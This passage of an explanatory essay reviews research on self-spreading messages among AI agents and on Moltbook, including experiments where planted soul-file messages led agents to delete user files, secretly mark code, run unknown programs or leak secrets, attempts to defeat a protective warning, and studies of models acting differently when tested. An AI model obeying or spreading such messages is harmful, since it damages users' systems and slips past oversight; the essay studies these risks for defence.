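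The messages became milder as they spread, but probably not through selection. If the milder versions had spread better, the infection rate should have risen as they took over, but it didn't. The agents seem to have changed the messages in a consistent direction each time they copied them, much as people do when they retell a story.

The researchers also tested messages that asked agents to take an action instead of adopting a belief. Four spread in both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash: requests to create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly mark the user's code, delete the user's files, and run a program from an unknown source. A fifth, which asked agents to leak secrets, failed completely on Haiku but had some success on Gemini.

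An agent with one of these requests in its soul file infected 55% of the agents it met, on average. At that rate, cases grow if each infected agent meets just two others, which gives a reproduction number of 1.1. If the request was in some other file, the agent infected 17%, mostly because it never brought the request up.

Resistance varied a lot between models, and newer or more capable models aren't always safer. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action requests as Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and even the agent that started with the request in its soul file deleted it and warned the other agent.

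Agents with work to do spread the requests less, often because they got distracted and forgot. The strongest protection was a short paragraph telling agents to be wary of ideas that promote their own spread. This warning stopped the requests from spreading, and agents that received it often persuaded infected agents to clean up their files. The researchers tested more than 150 new messages designed to get past the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5. The most successful message infected about 5% of the agents it reached, and none spread further.

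The warning is about copying, not harm, so it blocks benign and harmful patterns alike. It could greatly reduce the number of cases without making the remaining patterns less harmful.

### What selection changed

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested whether the four action requests would adapt over chains of 20 steps. All four survived. For the cryptocurrency advertisement and the unknown program, some of the altered versions left at the end infected new agents more often than the originals did. For the other two, most changes died out and the surviving copies were nearly identical to the originals.

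This is better evidence of evolution than anything known about Spiral Personas, because the researchers could follow each line of descent and compare the altered versions with the original. But the setup was artificial, since they erased every file except the soul file between steps, partly to make the changes easier to track. None of the successful changes they describe made the requested action more harmful, and one turned an order into a gentler suggestion.

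The messages that evolved in the experiments often had a mystical or science-fiction style, with talk of resonance, persistence and networks of "nodes". Much of this resembles the language of Spiral Personas. To test whether selection had produced this style, the researchers had the same language model write new messages and compared them with the evolved ones.

| Theme | Share of new messages | Share of evolved messages |
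|---|---|---|
| Resonance, echoes or mirrors | 29% | 22% |
| Formal "protocols" | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness or persistence | 96% | 99% |
| Fake technical language | 36% | 45% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 86% | 79% |
| A coming convergence or unity | 50% | 14% |

Most of the themes were about as common before selection as after it, and talk of convergence became much rarer. All but one of the six models tested, Llama 3.3, tended to use such themes when asked to write a self-spreading message. This is further evidence that Spiral Personas could sound alike without sharing a common origin.

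The themes may still help a message spread. When the researchers removed them, harmful beliefs usually spread less well, though the message about American dominance spread better. The researchers also strengthened the themes in two models' internal activity, which made the models contact other agents more often. They caution that the signal they strengthened might have included a general tendency to spread ideas as well as the mystical style.

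### Harm to people and harm to the agent

These experiments test only part of Douglas's argument. The harmful messages threatened people or their computers, not the agent that carried the message. Nobody shut an agent down for neglecting its work or deleting files, so harm never shortened an infection and the trade-off could not occur. The researchers also usually chose the content in advance and selected for messages that kept it, so the amount of harm could evolve only a little.

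The results challenge Douglas's claim that nothing selects against harm to people once they aren't involved in transmission. An agent has to comply with a message before passing it on, and developers train many models to refuse harmful requests, so harmful messages spread less well even without people involved. Refusal limits their spread much as detection limits the spread of disease in Kennedy's account.

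But agents can refuse only what they recognize as harmful. Some agents deleted users' files because they believed it was useful. Selection could therefore favor harmful messages that look harmless. Agents running on models without this training might not resist even openly harmful messages.

### From the laboratory to Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, let researchers observe agents outside the laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues first built a small imitation of the site. They had six agents fill it with posts, then put a message where a new agent would see it first. If that agent took up the message, it lost its memory of the visit and returned two simulated hours later, when it could write its own post.

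Some messages infected the first agent that read them, but none infected a second, not even a harmless one that only asked agents to welcome newcomers. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and other posts distracted them. Agents that did take up a message reworded it so much that their own posts didn't infect others. With Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers succeeded about 60% of the time over one step, but only by having the agent run a program that overwrote its soul file, after which it no longer had to be persuaded to copy anything.

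The researchers then searched about 1.4 million real Moltbook posts from before mid-March 2026 and found roughly 2,000, written by about 400 accounts, that seemed to be attempts to start a mind virus. In nearly every group of similar posts, one or a few accounts wrote most of them. In the most prominent campaign, seven synchronized bots wrote most of the posts, asking agents to post in a particular community and pass the request on. Some other agents complied, but the activity ended soon after the bots stopped.

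Crustafarianism, the lobster-themed religion, was a partial exception. Other agents kept posting about it for a while after its main promoter slowed down, but it had also become popular among people, who could have told their agents to join in. The researchers found no evidence of a very successful mind virus on the site.

#### Harmful content on the site

Moltbook had plenty of harmful material, even if it wasn't spreading from agent to agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 kinds of malicious activity. In *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues classified about 2.5 million posts and comments from the site's first 40 days and labeled 27.6% of them toxic, manipulative or malicious. They did this automatically, based on similarity to 44,376 posts that two people had labeled. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites an earlier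 figure of 27% for about 44,000 posts, but the two estimates are probably not independent, since they share a labeling scheme and apparently many of the same posts.

Ten of the 30,528 authors wrote 20.5% of the harmful items. They received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes. Agents rarely downvoted anything, though (only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote), so the lack of downvotes may not mean that agents like harmful content.

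Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that only 19.9% of malicious comments appeared under malicious posts, and conclude that commenters often bring harmful material into otherwise safe discussions. But that share is higher than the roughly 7% expected if malicious comments landed on posts at random, since about 7% of all items were malicious. Some agents may have picked up the behavior from the post they were answering, or scammers may have gathered in the same places.

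*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence that harmful posts attracted attention. In the site's first nine days, posts that tried to manipulate or attack other agents had an average score of 309, against 51 for normal posts. However, the four highest-scoring posts, all attacks, together had about 2.8 million points on a site with 27,269 agents. Another post described a flaw in the voting system and gave code to exploit it. Even if all 15,915 attacks that the researchers detected were separate posts, those four would account for more than half of the attack posts' total score. The sixfold difference is therefore weak evidence of what agents preferred.

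Attack posts also received about twice as many comments, eight on average. But only 4.9% of the responses complied with the attack, or about 0.4 per post, while 7.5% warned others or reported it. Even if every agent that complied in a comment had then published a similar post, each attack post would have led to fewer than one new one on average. The true number could be higher, because some agents may have complied without commenting, or lower, because many of those that did comment probably passed nothing on.

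#### Whether agents influence one another

Studies of Moltbook differ on how much agents affect each other's behavior. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that an agent's later posts did not become more like the posts it had commented on. But *MoltNet* (2026) found that hostile early posts in a discussion led to more conflict in later replies, and that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes.

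These results may be compatible. An agent that replies in a hostile discussion has the hostile posts in its context. When it writes something new the next day, those posts may be gone from its context unless it saved them. A pattern that can't get into an agent's lasting instructions may therefore affect one conversation and then disappear, as most requests did in the chain experiment when agents kept them outside the soul file.

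Moltbook's operators had a much stronger influence. Agents fetched a file of instructions from the site every 30 minutes and followed it. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the number of posts fell by 48% when the operators rewrote the file around March 1 and told agents not to post just because time had passed. Whoever controlled that file could change the behavior of thousands of agents at once, without anything spreading between them. People were probably behind much of the other activity too, since it peaked during business hours in North America and Europe.

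Most of the harmful material on Moltbook seems to have come from accounts that posted in bulk, and their output could grow without any other agent copying it. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents are already selecting for harmful patterns.

### From a post to a future model

A pattern takes much longer to spread through training data because each round of copying has several steps. A developer has to collect the post and keep it when filtering the data. The model then has to learn something from the post and retain it through later training as an assistant. After the developer releases the model, the pattern has to show up in conversations, and users have to publish the results.

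#### How much text it takes

Manifestos might influence a model even if they make up a tiny fraction of its training data. Douglas points to research on data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants text in training data, and notes that the amount needed doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. This finding may not apply to manifestos, because people design planted text to have a particular effect, whereas ordinary manifestos vary and compete with many other descriptions of AI.

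If a fixed amount of text is enough for a model to learn a pattern, the pattern could spread through training data even if it severely harmed the people who post it, because their later posts would add little. This would also tend to weaken selection between versions of the pattern. If thousands of users published similar manifestos and a model learned a general mystical style from all of them, mild and harmful versions would benefit equally, regardless of which version produced more text. A more harmful version would gain an advantage only if the model reproduced that version in particular.

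Models can learn specific behaviors from descriptions of how an AI behaves. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another experiment, a model learned from documents that it used a certain programming style only when someone was testing it, and it then behaved that way.

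Marks and colleagues suggest that this happens because training text gives a model evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. The evidence can be indirect. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people, perhaps because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. If this explanation is right, thousands of manifestos by "awakened" chatbots could make later assistants somewhat more likely to act like awakened chatbots. But in these experiments, researchers trained models directly on text chosen for the purpose, so we can't infer how much effect scattered posts have when they are mixed with everything else.

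#### A test with Moltbook posts

In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) measured how training on posts by AI agents affects a model. They collected about 232,000 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days and used them to further train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chatbot model. For comparison, they trained other copies on an equal amount of Reddit text. They then gave each version a multiple-choice test of truthfulness and had another language model score how well each version's answers fitted human values.

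| Further training | Truthfulness | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 93.1 |
| Moltbook, light | 23.1% | 90.6 |
| Moltbook, medium | 21.2% | 80.0 |
| Moltbook, heavy | 18.7% | 92.5 |
| Reddit, light | 20.9% | 92.5 |
| Reddit, medium | 21.3% | 75.0 |
| Reddit, heavy | 21.4% | 86.9 |

Heavy training on Moltbook posts cut truthfulness by about half. Training on Reddit text reduced it nearly as much, so most of the damage probably came from training a chatbot on forum posts of any kind, rather than from AI having written them. The alignment scores are too noisy to rank the two sources, and the heavily trained Moltbook model scored almost the same as the original.

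Brach and colleagues used only forum posts for the extra training, which probably exaggerates the posts' influence compared with ordinary training. But most Moltbook posts had nothing to do with self-propagating patterns, so cryptocurrency promotions and agents' introductions could have hidden the effect of those patterns. They also didn't test whether their models tried to spread anything. A better test would be to train separate copies of a model on Spiral manifestos, ordinary mystical writing and plain forum posts, then count how often each copy started Spiral personas with new users.

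#### Few rounds of selection

Even if training data carries a pattern faithfully, each round of copying takes a long time. Douglas acknowledges that feedback is much slower through large training runs than through daily posting. Spiral Personas rose in April 2025, about 20 months before December 2026. If it takes six months to a year for a post to influence a released model and for that model's users to post in turn, there has been time for one to three complete rounds.

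With so few rounds, small advantages can't build up. A version that leaves 50% more copies than its rival each round would become only 3.4 times as common relative to that rival after three rounds. Ten rounds would take five to ten years. In the meantime, the models that start most of the cases might also change for unrelated reasons, as happened when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

Developers also choose what goes into training data. Douglas recommends filtering out Spiral content, which would remove one route of spread. But a filter for spirals and symbols could miss dangerous manifestos written in plain language, as could moderators who remove whatever looks strange. Developers can also add text to counter harmful content, such as the examples of well-behaved AI characters that Marks and colleagues recommend.

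After a new model's release, harm to its users can limit a pattern's spread, even though the original poster's health no longer affects it. If the model caused obvious harm, its developer would have a strong reason to withdraw it, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update, and to change the data for the next one. This is closer to animal breeding than to natural selection, because people examine the results and choose what to keep. But they can select only on what they notice, so a pattern that slowly isolated its users might survive several generations of models.

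Training would also make public and private patterns harder to separate. A model trained on public manifestos could produce similar personas for people who have never read one and would never post one. If those personas were harmful, much of the harm would occur in private relationships, and comparing users who post with those who don't would miss the role of public posting.
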